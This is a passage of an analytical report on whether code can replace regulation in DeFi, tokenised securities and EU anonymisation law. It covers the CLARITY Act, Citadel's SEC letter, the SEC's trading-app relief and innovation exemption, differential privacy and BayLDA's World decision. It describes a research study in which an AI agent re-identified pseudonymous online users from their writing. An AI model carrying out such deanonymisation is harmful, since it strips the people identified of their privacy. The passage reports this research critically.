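This is a good answer for the pools, and it counts against the word "inevitable". Tornado Cash's pools have run since 2020 without anybody governing them. But they do a very simple job, taking in a fixed amount and paying out the same amount. Nobody can repair them if they have a fault. The economists' argument is much stronger for lending and for trading with borrowed money, where conditions keep changing.

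The Fund's thought experiment also tests the wrong thing for most protocols. If the three investors in the imaginary lending protocol disappeared, it would go on making loans, which shows that it can run without them from day to day. But they might still have been able to change the rules or take the deposits the day before. A regulator needs to know who has that power, even if they have never used it.

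### The CLARITY Act

Congress has tried to write a test of control into law. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. The version that reached the Senate floor in September 2026 was more than 600 pages long. Its DeFi provisions developed from a bill the House passed in July 2025 and a draft the Senate Banking Committee published in January 2026.

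The House bill exempts some activities around a DeFi trading protocol from registration, but only if the protocol follows rules fixed in advance in its code and customers keep control of their own assets. The protocol does not qualify if one person, or a group acting together by agreement, has the authority to change how it works in any important way, so an administrator key held by the developers would normally disqualify it. The Senate committee's draft called systems that fail such a test "non-decentralized finance trading protocols" and directed regulators to write rules applying the duties of financial firms to the people who control them.

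This is a sensible way to separate Tornado Cash's pools from bZx before the handover, but DAOs are harder to classify. The House bill treats a DAO's voters as separate unless they are under common control or have agreed to act together. The three investors in the lending example could together pass any change they liked, but if each voted for what made money, there might be no agreement between them, and their protocol could count as decentralised. A test based on voting outcomes would treat their protocol as centralised, but it would be less predictable, because a protocol might gain or lose its status whenever a large holder bought or sold.

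The House bill would also have helped developers in Storm's position. It would not treat developers as money transmitters merely for publishing or maintaining software if they cannot move users' assets without someone else's approval. Storm's lawyers asked for nearly the same rule, but Failla refused to find it in the existing statute.

On 15 September 2026 a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill failed in the Senate, with 49 votes for and 50 against. It needed 60. All the Democrats who voted opposed it, as did four Republicans and both independents, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

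NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported that opponents thought the bill's rules were too lenient, and that critics objected to giving most of the work to the CFTC, which is much smaller than the SEC. The industry publicly argued that the bill would bring regulation. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of the crypto company Coinbase, called it "an abomination" that tens of millions of Americans were investing without clear oversight.

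Senators never voted on any one part of the bill, so the vote is little evidence of what they thought of the test of control. Cynthia Lummis, the Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on digital assets, wrote on 21 October that the Democrats had rejected protections for customers' money, but EconoTimes pointed out that senators hadn't voted separately on those either. On 22 October the bill was still awaiting action in the Senate.

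Without a statute, developers depend on promises that officials can take back, such as Galeotti's statement and the relief that SEC staff gave trading apps in April. NPR noted how quickly the SEC went from policing crypto aggressively under President Biden to an approach the industry liked much better under President Trump. Developers' legal risk could rise or fall with a change of administration even if their protocol's code stayed the same.

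## Whether the code does the work of the rule: trading software and tokenised securities

Developers who admit they control a system can still argue that its code already does what the law requires. Their best examples are tokenised securities, which are shares, bonds or fund units turned into tokens on a blockchain. The law restricts who may buy some securities and how much they may own, and a programmer can write many of these restrictions into the token.

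### How a token can enforce a rule

ERC-3643 is a public standard for such tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. The owner of an ordinary token can send it to any address, but an ERC-3643 token moves only after a series of checks:

1. A firm that the issuer trusts examines an investor's passport and other papers. It signs a digital certificate of the result, for example that the investor has passed an identity check. The papers stay off the blockchain.
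2. The issuer's agent enters the investor's wallet in an identity registry, which links the wallet to the investor's certificates and country. The wallets with every certificate the issuer requires make up the list of approved wallets.
3. When an owner tries to send tokens, the token's contract looks up the recipient's wallet. If it isn't on the approved list, the transfer fails.
4. The contract then applies the issuer's other rules. These might cap the number of investors, exclude certain countries, or stop anyone from holding more than 2% of the shares.
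5. If the transfer passes every check, the tokens move.

This is prevention of the kind Cavoukian wanted, since a sale to an unapproved wallet doesn't go through.

The standard also lets the issuer's agents freeze a wallet, halt all transfers, move tokens without the owner's consent, and restore the holdings of an investor who has lost a key. The power to restore holdings fixes a serious fault in programs that allow no exceptions. But an issuer with these powers cannot claim that nobody could take a customer's shares. Its argument is closer to the AI companies' claim that a competent firm is in charge, and the token can be no more reliable than the people who keep the list.

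### A trade that passes every check

Suppose a customer on the approved list wants 100 tokenised shares in a company whose ordinary shares cost $100 each on the stock exchange. She buys them from an automated market maker. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, the main trade group for American brokers, describes this in a letter to the SEC as a smart contract that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by a mathematical formula, rather than matching buyers with sellers (SIFMA 2026).

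The best-known formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds x shares and y dollars, a customer who buys n shares has to pay an amount p such that

(x − n)(y + p) = xy.

Her average price per share is therefore y/(x − n), ignoring fees. If the pool holds 1,000 shares and $100,000, the starting price is $100, the same as on the exchange. But she is buying 100 of the pool's 1,000 shares, so she pays an average of $111.11 each, or $11,111 in all, compared with about $10,000 on the exchange.

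She could pay even more. Pending orders on many blockchains are public, and another approved investor may see hers and pay to have his own trade processed first. If he buys 50 shares just before her, she pays $12,384. He then sells his 50 shares back to the pool at a profit of $1,273, which equals the extra amount she paid. All the wallets involved are on the approved list, and all the transfers pass the checks.

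Code offers her some protection by letting her set a limit on slippage, the difference between the price the app quotes and the price she finally pays. A 5% limit would have cancelled her trade once the other investor got in ahead of her. It would not have helped with the original purchase, because $111.11 was the price the app had quoted.

Other traders would soon notice that shares cost more in the pool than on the exchange and sell into the pool until the prices matched. That helps the next customer but does not refund the first one, and it works less well at night, when the exchange is closed. Bad prices can also do damage beyond a single purchase. SIFMA (2025) told the SEC that during recent market stress, some crypto platforms had valued customers' holdings at the platform's own price and sold them off as that price collapsed, even though prices elsewhere had fallen less.

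The code can also fail to identify the true owner. In the United States, an investor who gains control of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. Suppose an investor wants to build a stake secretly, and the company's token limits each holder to 2%. He lends money to five friends. Each passes the identity check, buys 1.9% and signs a private agreement to vote as he directs. He controls 9.5% of the votes without appearing in the registry. A better program might detect that the friends' money came from one wallet, so he would send it by bank transfer. To catch him, someone would have to find the agreements or trace the transfers.

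### Citadel's list

*Tokenized U.S. Equity Securities & DeFi Trading Protocols* (2025) makes the most detailed case against relying on code in the stock market. Citadel Securities, the largest American market maker (a firm that makes money by standing ready to buy and sell), sent it as a letter to the SEC on 2 December. The firm objected to letting people trade tokenised shares outside the rules for exchanges and brokers, but not to the shares themselves. It wanted blockchain records to be able to serve as definitive proof of who owns a share, and it saw advantages in faster settlement.

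American law defines an exchange as any group that provides a marketplace for bringing together buyers and sellers of securities. Citadel argued that many DeFi protocols fit this definition. Founders, foundations and governance bodies write and update the code, publish manuals and advertise. The code brings orders together by fixed rules, which customers accept when they send an order. Citadel's letter compares this to the traders who started the first American stock exchange around a buttonwood tree, who also did little more than agree on some rules. Citadel also argued that the trading apps often look like brokers, since they charge a fee per trade and choose which venues to connect to.

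The letter then lists 13 protections that customers would lose if these venues and apps did not have to register. Citadel meant the list as a warning, but it also helps test how much of a regulator's work a program can do. The table sorts some of the protections.

| Protection | What code can do | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Stop trades when the main exchange halts the stock | Decide that a piece of news justifies a halt |
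| Reporting of trades | Record each trade on a public ledger | Report trades made off the ledger |
| Keeping customers' assets separate | Leave the tokens in the customer's own wallet | Check that the firm holding the real shares still has them |
| Identity checks | Block wallets that nobody has approved | Find out whose money it is |
| Fair access | Apply the same terms to every approved customer | Decide whether the terms are fair |
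| Best execution (getting customers the best deal) | Compare prices on a fixed list of venues | Choose the venues and weigh price against other risks |
| Surveillance | Flag odd patterns of trading | Judge whether a trader meant to deceive |
| Minimum capital | Add up what a firm owns on the ledger | Find its debts elsewhere |

Code can apply a rule, even an exact one, only when the relevant facts are on the ledger. Auer's embedded supervision had the same limit. Some offences also depend on what a person intended. Spoofing, for example, means trying to mislead other traders about demand by placing orders you plan to cancel. An honest trader who changes her mind may leave the same record.

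One figure in Citadel's letter is weak evidence about protocols that never hold customers' money. The letter cites a finding that more than 40% of the digital asset platforms that have failed since 2014 left their users with nothing, but that finding covers trading venues in general, including those that held their customers' money. Citadel's better point is that customers with their own wallets can still lose control of their assets when they deposit tokens in a pool, or buy a token from a company that keeps the real share on their behalf.

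Citadel also objected on legal grounds. Congress told the SEC to link the country's stock markets into one national system, and Citadel argued that only Congress could allow a "shadow" market to grow beside it, even with conditions such as a cap on the number of stocks. Citadel makes its money in the existing market and has an obvious interest in keeping out competitors with lighter duties, so its claims should be checked. But the list of missing protections is accurate enough to deserve an answer.

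### What the crypto industry answered

The Blockchain Association, a trade group, replied with a letter of its own. It objected to treating people as intermediaries when they "do not themselves perform regulated securities functions". It accepted that this objection does not cover somebody who in fact operates a trading venue, and it did not argue that platforms for tokenised shares were always outside the law. It wanted the SEC to move step by step, as Atkins and Peirce had been doing.

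This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Both sides think the law should regulate people by what they do, whatever technology they use. The Association would ask whether each person runs a venue or handles trades. Citadel starts with the whole system, sees that it does what a stock exchange does, and then looks for the people who earn fees from it.

The two methods lead to different results when several groups divide the work. One group may write the pool's contract, a second run the website, a third supply the shares and a fourth decide the order of transactions. Under the Association's approach, perhaps none of them performs a regulated function, in which case nobody owes the customer with the $111 shares anything. Under Citadel's, a programmer who still collects a small fee from an old contract might have to answer for prices she cannot affect. A regulator would need to use both methods,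 because Citadel's seems better for finding out which protections are missing and the Association's for deciding who could fairly be made to supply them.

### The April statement on trading apps

The SEC's staff addressed trading apps first, in the *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), published on 13 April. It applies to websites, phone apps and browser extensions that help customers trade tokenised and other crypto securities from their own wallets. In describing how these apps work, the staff cite the safe harbour proposal from a16z and the DeFi Education Fund. The staff will not object if a provider that meets twelve conditions operates without registering as a broker.

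Five of the conditions mainly concern the architecture of the app:

- Customers must be able to change any default setting, and the app must give them educational material to help them do it.
- If the app displays one route for a trade, customers must be able to see any others.
- If it displays several, customers must be able to sort them by something objective, such as price or speed.
- The software must work from objective parameters that the provider has disclosed and that outsiders can verify.
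- Apart from the functions the staff describe, the app must not exercise any discretion over trades or market information.

Another five concern the provider's conduct:

- It selects the trading venues to which the app connects by default.
- It must have procedures for vetting those venues and the default settings on objective grounds.
- It may advertise the app but may not urge customers to make a particular trade.
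- The app may not describe a route as the "best price" or the "most reliable".
- The provider may charge only a fixed fee, which can be a percentage of the trade but must not vary with the product or the venue.

The last two mostly concern disclosure. A provider with a stake in one of the venues must say so and connect to that venue on the same terms as outsiders. It must also tell customers about nine subjects, including its fees, its conflicts of interest and the fact that the SEC does not regulate it in this role.

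The staff did not sort the conditions this way, and a few could go in more than one group, but on any sensible count at least half depend on how a firm behaves. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* observes that the conditions seem to follow rules that already apply to brokers. The staff accepted that customers who keep their own assets and make their own choices need less from a broker, but they did not conclude that an app's code does a broker's job. They still asked the provider to behave in several ways like a good broker.

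An outsider can check most of the architecture by using the app and examining its software. Checking whether a provider vets venues on objective grounds would require its internal records, but the staff say only that keeping books and records "may be helpful" to a provider in showing that it qualifies. The statement doesn't require a provider to tell the SEC that it is relying on the relief. The disclosure conditions require a provider to describe its cybersecurity policies, "if any", which seems to allow an app with no policy as long as it tells its customers.

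Under the relief, the customer buying 100 shares would get a list of routes that she could sort by price. That would help if the list included a cheaper pool. A registered broker would have to look for a good price for her, whereas with the app she has to search for one herself, and only among venues the provider chose.

### The limits of the staff's promise

The relief excludes nine services, including holding customers' assets, giving investment advice, arranging loans, and taking or routing orders. An app may turn a customer's choices into a command for a venue the app has selected, but it may not route the customer's order. WilmerHale's lawyers note that the staff appear to treat these as different activities. Another law firm, Dechert, says the permitted services in some respects resemble those of an introducing broker, which deals with customers while another firm carries out their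 trades.

The staff also changed their position on fees. They had historically held that anyone paid per trade in connection with securities must register as a broker, according to WilmerHale, although a federal court in New York had already ruled that commissions alone were not enough to require it. The new terms are stricter than those for American brokers in one respect. Apps that rely on the statement may not accept payment for order flow (money from a market maker in return for sending it customers' orders), which brokers may accept if they disclose it. This ban is easy to write into the conditions, and it removes one of the main reasons an app might have for steering customers to a bad price. But because it governs the firm's business, no customer could verify compliance by reading code.

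The apps could lose this relief. The staff will consider the statement withdrawn in April 2031 unless the Commission acts sooner, and they can withdraw it earlier. By its own terms the statement has no legal force, and the commissioners have neither approved nor rejected it. A court could still find that one of these apps is a broker. WilmerHale also lists questions the staff left open, such as what the apps must do about money laundering.

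Commissioner Peirce praised the staff for publishing the statement. She also wanted public comments to help the SEC write a proper rule in which it would reconsider terms such as "broker" in light of new technology. Her response is sensible, because the staff promised restraint without settling what "broker" means.

### An exemption for trading venues

The SEC went further on 17 September 2026, two days after the CLARITY Act stalled in the Senate. It issued what it calls the innovation exemption, this time as an order from the Commission itself. The order lets "tokenized securities venues" trade tokenised versions of exchange-listed stocks through automated market makers without registering as exchanges. It also exempts some firms that supply tokens to the market makers' pools from registering as dealers. Both exemptions last five years.

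Under the conditions the SEC (2026) announced, a venue may offer only a limited number of stocks and a limited volume of trading in each. Its smart contracts must be public, open to audit, and on a blockchain that anyone can use. Each token must carry the same rights as the ordinary share, and trading must stop whenever the main exchange halts the stock. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) adds that a venue may not lend customers money to buy tokens. The venue must also publish details of trades soon after they happen, disclose its fees and conflicts, and keep records that the SEC can see. The laws against fraud and manipulation still apply.

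Only customers who meet the venue's standards may trade, so the venue has to keep something like ERC-3643's list of approved wallets. This is a long way from what some in the industry had wanted. Citadel's letter quotes one supporter of DeFi, J.W. Verret, as saying that "KYC'd DeFi is not DeFi". (KYC, or "know your customer", means identity checks.)

Several protections on Citadel's list, including trading halts, reporting and disclosure, are therefore back in some form. The largest omission is the rules that tie together prices on different exchanges. Morrison Foerster explains that those rules are designed for buyers and sellers who post competing offers, and are hard to apply to a pool that calculates its price from whatever it contains. That is true, but it doesn't show that code can replace the rules, because the pool's formula doesn't do what they do. The SEC gave the rules up because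 they did not fit, and a customer who pays $111 for a $100 share bears the cost. The limits on volume should keep the total damage small, but they may also keep the pools small, and orders move the price more in a small pool.

This is Fischer's main complaint in *The SEC Just Unleashed the Biggest Shift* (2026). Fischer, policy director of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, expects the same stock to trade at different prices in different pools, to the benefit of high-frequency traders. She adds that a venue can open 30 days after giving notice unless the SEC objects. Customers who keep tokens in their own wallets also lose the insurance that comes with a brokerage account. Fischer goes too far in calling the venues "unregulated", because the conditions and the fraud laws apply to them. But records protect customers only if somebody reads them, and she is right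 that nobody has to examine a venue before it opens.

### How the SEC made the exemption

The order took effect as soon as the SEC published it, and the SEC asked for comments at the same time. Nasdaq, a registered exchange, had completed a slower process earlier that year. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), Nasdaq filed a plan to trade securities in tokenised form in September 2025. The SEC published the plan for comment that month and approved an amended version on 18 March 2026. The SEC could therefore allow tokenised shares under the existing rules and hear objections first.

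The commissioners defended the exemption. According to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026), Atkins called the order an interim step towards lasting rules, now that Congress had failed to act. Peirce described it as "limited in nature" and as a chance to watch how tokenised stocks trade. Mark Uyeda pointed out that the SEC had used exemptions to let money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds develop.

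Uyeda's precedents are good evidence that an exemption can lead to something useful. Exchange-traded funds operated under exemptions for more than 25 years before the SEC adopted a general rule for them in 2019. But each sponsor generally had to apply individually and explain its plans to the SEC first. The innovation exemption admits any venue that says it meets the conditions, so checking venues afterwards matters more.

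Supporters of the industry thought the timing was more strategic. *Plan B Is Already Operational*, a newsletter by crypto research regulation lab (2026), argued that the SEC must have had its 60-page order ready before the Senate voted, because nobody writes one that long in two days. It reported that the first venue gave notice on 4 October.

Companies whose shares might trade on these venues have been among the strongest objectors. The exemption lets an outside firm tokenise a company's stock without its permission, although the venue must first notify the company and let it object. Some companies had begun to receive notices by 19 October, according to SIFMA's *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026). SIFMA asked the SEC to require a company's active consent, or at least to allow more time for objections and let a company opt out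 of all venues at once. It also asked how the trading limits would work across several venues and who would count as the beneficial owner of a tokenised share, which is the problem of the five friends. The SEC would have to amend its order to make some of these changes.

The first big test was a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Graham (2026) reported in *The SEC’s innovation exemption is facing its first test* that more than 20 companies had objected to it by late October. It still launched on 23 November, with 113 tokenised stocks and funds open around the clock to eligible American customers of OKX, according to Basis Desk's *Securitize Powers OKXICE Tokenized Securities Venue* (2026). In early December, Basar (2026) reported in *First TSV Trade Provides Template* on the first trade on a tokenised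 securities venue, which involved Canton Strategic Holdings. Basar presented it as a way for public companies to put their shares on a blockchain while keeping control of them.

A few weeks of trading is too little to show whether customers get fair prices. But the order requires venues to publish their trades in machine-readable form, so anyone can compare a pool's prices with the exchange's, minute by minute. If the gaps turn out to be tiny, Citadel's and Fischer's warnings about price will look exaggerated, and the SEC will have good evidence for a permanent rule. The same data will be less useful for finding out who really owns the shares.

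### Regulation Crypto Assets

The exemption covers only trading between investors. A company that wants to sell new tokens to the public needs some other permission, which is covered by the SEC's second project, Regulation Crypto Assets. The newsletter that reported the first venue's notice treats the exemption and the regulation together as a substitute for the bill that Congress failed to pass.

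Regulation Crypto Assets leaves brokers and exchanges under their existing rules because it addresses a different risk. When a company sells a new token, the buyer's main risk is that the company knows more than she does, so the law requires disclosure, which an exemption can reduce or replace. Brokers and exchanges come under a separate statute because they can mishandle an order or favour one customer over another even when the issuer has told the truth. A start-up might therefore qualify to sell a token without full registration, while the firm that brokers the token for customers would still have to register unless the April statement or another exemption covered it.

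## Whether the protection is as strong as claimed: anonymous data

A start-up that wins an exemption from the SEC must still obey the laws against fraud. European privacy law offers firms more, because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. A firm holding such data needs no legal ground for using it and may sell it to anyone. It doesn't have to tell anyone about the data, delete it on request or keep it secure. No other substitution claim in privacy law goes as far. Encryption, for example, can excuse a firm from sending breach notices, but anonymity removes every duty in the regulation, including privacy by design under Article 25.

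Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the GDPR, data is anonymous if it does not relate to an "identified or identifiable" person. To decide whether somebody is identifiable, a firm has to consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of the cost, the time and the technology, including how the technology is developing. *A guide to the EU's unclear anonymization standards*, by Burt, Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi, calls this one of the most important provisions in EU data law and criticises it as unclear. A firm can treat its data as anonymous without anyone approving its decision first.

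### Anonymous and pseudonymous

Firms often call data anonymous when it is only pseudonymous, meaning somebody could link it back to people using extra information kept elsewhere. Suppose a hospital replaces each patient's name with a random code and locks away the list matching codes to names. The file is pseudonymous, and the GDPR still applies to the hospital, although the codes help it meet its duty to keep the data secure. If the hospital publishes only the number of asthma patients in a large city, that number is almost certainly anonymous.

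The difficult cases lie in between. The hospital might destroy the list of codes but leave each patient's birth date, sex and postcode in the file. It could then say that nobody has a key, but a neighbour who knows those three facts about a patient might still be able to identify the patient's record.

In *Anonymity-washing* (2025), Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues use the title term for misrepresenting how anonymous a dataset is. They blame it on inconsistent legal interpretations, technical misunderstandings and outdated guidance from regulators, so a firm may overstate its protection without meaning to deceive.

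### How few facts it takes

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the ZIP code, birth date and sex of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical records in a file without names. Companies that release such files usually argue that a match proves little because the files are incomplete. If an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, an employer may find one record that matches an employee, but that record could belong to another customer with the same details, and the employee's own record could be among the 99,000 that were not published.

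Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested this defence. They built a statistical model that learns from a small sample how common each detail is and which details go together. It then estimates whether anyone else in the whole population would match a record. If p is the chance that a random person has a given set of details, and n is the size of the population, the chance that a person with those details is the only one is

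ξ = (1 − p)^(n − 1).

The model put the chance that nobody else shared Weld's three details at 58%. Sweeney's match had a higher chance of being right, 77%, because if one other person had shared those details, she would still have had an even chance of choosing the right record. If the file had also listed his number of children, five, her match would have had a 99.8% chance of being right.

To check the model, the three researchers used census and survey data from the United States, Turkey and France to make 210 test populations, the largest with almost nine million people. Since they had the complete data, they knew who was unique. Given one unique person and one who was not, the model identified the unique one 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the population. When it was trained on only 1% of the people, about one in 15 of those it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not.

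The study's most famous figure is that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people unique. Rocher and colleagues calculated it for Massachusetts, though their abstract applies it to all Americans. To identify a unique person in the data, a snooper must also already know those facts about a named person, but data brokers sell such facts. The paper mentions that Experian sold a file with 248 attributes per household, covering 120 million Americans.

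The study therefore seriously weakens the claim that deleting the names from a detailed file about individuals and releasing only a sample makes the data anonymous. Its findings apply much less to published totals. It also gives regulators a way to test a firm's claim of anonymity without data on the whole population.

### Re-identification by AI agents

Rocher's method needs records laid out in columns, such as age and ZIP code. Language models can now identify people from ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an AI agent internet access and asked it to identify users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, from their pseudonymous profiles. They also asked it to identify people whom Anthropic had interviewed about working with AI. When the agent named somebody, it was usually right, and it did work that would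 take a human investigator hours.

The researchers also automated the search for people who appear in two separate databases. A language model reads what each person has written and lists clues to their identity. The system then finds people in the other database with similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects weak matches. In one test, the researchers split a Reddit user's history in half and tested whether the system could match the halves. This is artificial, because real people may write differently under another name, but it means the researchers know the correct match.

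All these people were pseudonymous from the start, so the results don't show that data which once met the legal test for anonymity now fails it. They do make the test harder to meet, because the time and cost of identifying someone are factors under Recital 26, and both are falling. If the people in a file become easy to identify, a firm can delete its own copy but can't recall the copies it has sold.

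### Differential privacy

Rocher and colleagues wanted the law to recognise systems with provable privacy. The best-known approach is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists defined in 2006. It adds enough randomness to a result that the result reveals little about any one person.

Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and M is the method that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

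Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the result. If ε is zero, that person's data has no effect on the probability of any result, which is perfectly private but useless. As ε rises, the results become more accurate and reveal more. The limit holds no matter what else a snooper knows or how good AI becomes, so it supports a much stronger form of the "nobody can" argument than deleting names does.

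For example, suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have used an illegal drug. Each person flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

A person who has used the drug says "yes" three quarters of the time, and a person who has not says it one quarter of the time. The true answer therefore changes the chance of a "yes" by a factor of 3. Since e^ε = 3, ε is about 1.1.

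The researcher can still estimate how many people have used the drug. If 3,500 of 10,000 people say "yes", she subtracts the 2,500 that the second coin would produce on average and doubles the remaining 1,000. About 2,000 people have used the drug, but she can't be sure about any of them. If she had thought there was a 10% chance that a particular woman had used it, a "yes" raises that only to 25%.

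Now suppose the researcher asks the same woman five times, with new coin flips each time, and she always says "yes". Each answer multiplies the odds by 3, so five multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. The researcher's suspicion rises from 10% to 96%, and the total ε to about 5.5. Each answer met the formula's privacy guarantee, but repeating the question removed most of the protection.

A company that collects answers through an app could prevent this by having each phone save its first randomised answer and send the same one every time. It could also limit the number of questions. But somebody has to check that the company does these things, that the coin flips are random, and that the true answers never leave the phone. People can check some of this if the code is public, but they would need the company's records to find out how many answers it has collected from each person and under how many different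 settings.

The GDPR also sets no maximum for ε. A company could truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε of 10, which allows one person's data to change the chance of a result by up to a factor of about 22,000. Regulators can use ε to measure privacy loss, and they have no such unit for AI misuse, but they haven't agreed on a limit for it.

### What Deloitte could not see

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, had to decide whether data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The SRB had replaced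 the names with random codes that only it could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*.

Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled its decision, and the supervisor appealed.

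The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may prevent a recipient such as Deloitte from identifying anybody. But it also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify who wrote them, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

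The appeal covered only points of law, so the judges did not test whether Deloitte could have worked out who wrote the comments. They set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The supervisor kept its authority over the SRB, but under the ruling the law may not apply to a recipient of the data. Whether it applies depends partly on what other people do. If a thief stole the list of codes and published it, the recipient could identify everyone in the file.

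*A landmark ruling without a sequel* describes the disagreement behind the case. Regulators have long treated pseudonymised data as personal because re-identification is always possible in theory, while practitioners reply that this makes anonymisation unusable in practice. The Court moved some way towards the practitioners by considering how realistic re-identification is for the actual recipients of the data.

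The European Data Protection Board followed with draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The risk of re-identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice (Lewis Silkin, *Schrodinger's data*, 2026). Firms have to consider whether someone could link records to a person, even without certainty, or infer enough to single a person out. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that failing one of these criteria does not automatically make data personal, but the firm would probably have to investigate further.

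The draft looks too generous to firms that properly assessed their data under the old guidance, which the Board's predecessor issued in 2014. Lewis Silkin reports that these firms would not need a new assessment, though the Board calls periodic reviews good practice. That is a weak safeguard for files full of people's own writing, given what Lermen and colleagues' agent could do in 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

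In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if another company could. Stalla-Bourdillon argues in *Deja vu in data protection* that the Commission has been pressing for a low threshold for anonymity, including in the SRB case, and that it shows a limited understanding of what good anonymisation involves. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that more than 130 civil society organisations and unions called the package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted.

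The proposal is attractive to small firms, which could handle coded data without complying with a law meant for people who know the names. But an advertising company could also keep detailed profiles under code numbers, use them to decide what each person sees, and say it didn't know who anyone was.

National governments rejected the change to the definition. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to agree a text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-Omnibus' *Data Privacy Ranking*. If the Council prevails,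 regulators will keep the jurisdiction they have now. Legislators have been arguing over whose ability to identify people should count, which they can do without examining any particular company's data.

### World's iris codes

The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, closely examined the data of World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman co-founded the project to let people prove online that they are human and have registered only once. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. World compares the new code with every code it already has and refuses the registration if one is too similar. Otherwise, the person gets a digital ID and some of World's cryptocurrency.

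World argued that iris codes were not personal data because it did not link them to names, nobody could rebuild an iris from a code, and the system checked only that a person was new, not who the person was. In May 2024 it added a stronger protection, secure multiparty computation, which splits each code into two shares. In the simplest version, a computer takes a code such as 1011 and generates a random string, say 0110, as the first share. The second share, 1101, has a 1 wherever the code and the random string differ and a 0 wherever they match. Each share alone looks random, but two companies holding one each can work out together how similar a new code is to the old one without reconstructing the old one. World said that it then deleted the original codes.

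BayLDA had opened its investigation in April 2023. According to its decision (BayLDA, 2025), officials inspected two of the companies involved, used the app themselves, and studied World's consent forms and risk assessments. They also read the contracts between the companies that held the shares.

BayLDA rejected the claim of anonymity for two main reasons. The first was that both companies holding shares had to follow the instructions of the Worldcoin Foundation, which ran the system. One was a subsidiary of the Foundation and the other was a close partner, and both kept their shares on Amazon's cloud. World pointed out that its contracts imposed a penalty for combining the shares, but BayLDA answered that the Foundation could waive it. Courts in DeFi cases also asked whether people who say they cannot do something could change the arrangement that stops them.

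BayLDA's other reason was that World used the codes, and later the shares, to tell each person apart from everyone else and decide whether to register and pay them. Recital 26 mentions this "singling out" as a way of identifying someone. World could fairly object that, on this reasoning, no system that recognises a returning user can be anonymous, however good its cryptography. That does seem to follow, but it also seems right, since World affects a person as an individual when it turns her away because of her eyes, even if nobody knows her name.

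BayLDA was less convincing when it claimed that World could obtain iris codes from ordinary photographs online. World replied that the Orb needs special high-resolution infrared cameras. BayLDA thought a rough copy of a code might be enough to make a match. But its point about purpose would hold even if no photograph could produce a usable code.

BayLDA announced its orders in *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (December 2024). World had to obtain explicit consent for storing the data and comparing it with new registrations, give users a way to have it erased, and delete data it had collected without a proper legal basis. BayLDA also reprimanded the Foundation for keeping the original codes in plain text for almost ten months. It reserved the power to impose a fine and left a detailed technical examination of the new system for later. It accepted that splitting the codes might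 improve security, so the safeguard could help World comply with the law but not exempt World from it.

World said that the decision concerned processes it had already discontinued, and that third parties, including universities, now held the fragments, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. World appealed, seeking a ruling on whether its technology meets the legal definition of anonymisation (ID Tech's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete Biometric Data Over GDPR Violations* (2024)). The new arrangement better answers BayLDA's point about control, because the officials had written that the result might be different if an independent party processed some of the fragments on its own authority. After the SRB ruling, a university with one meaningless fragment might argue that it holds no personal data, but World would still be using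 the fragments to recognise people.

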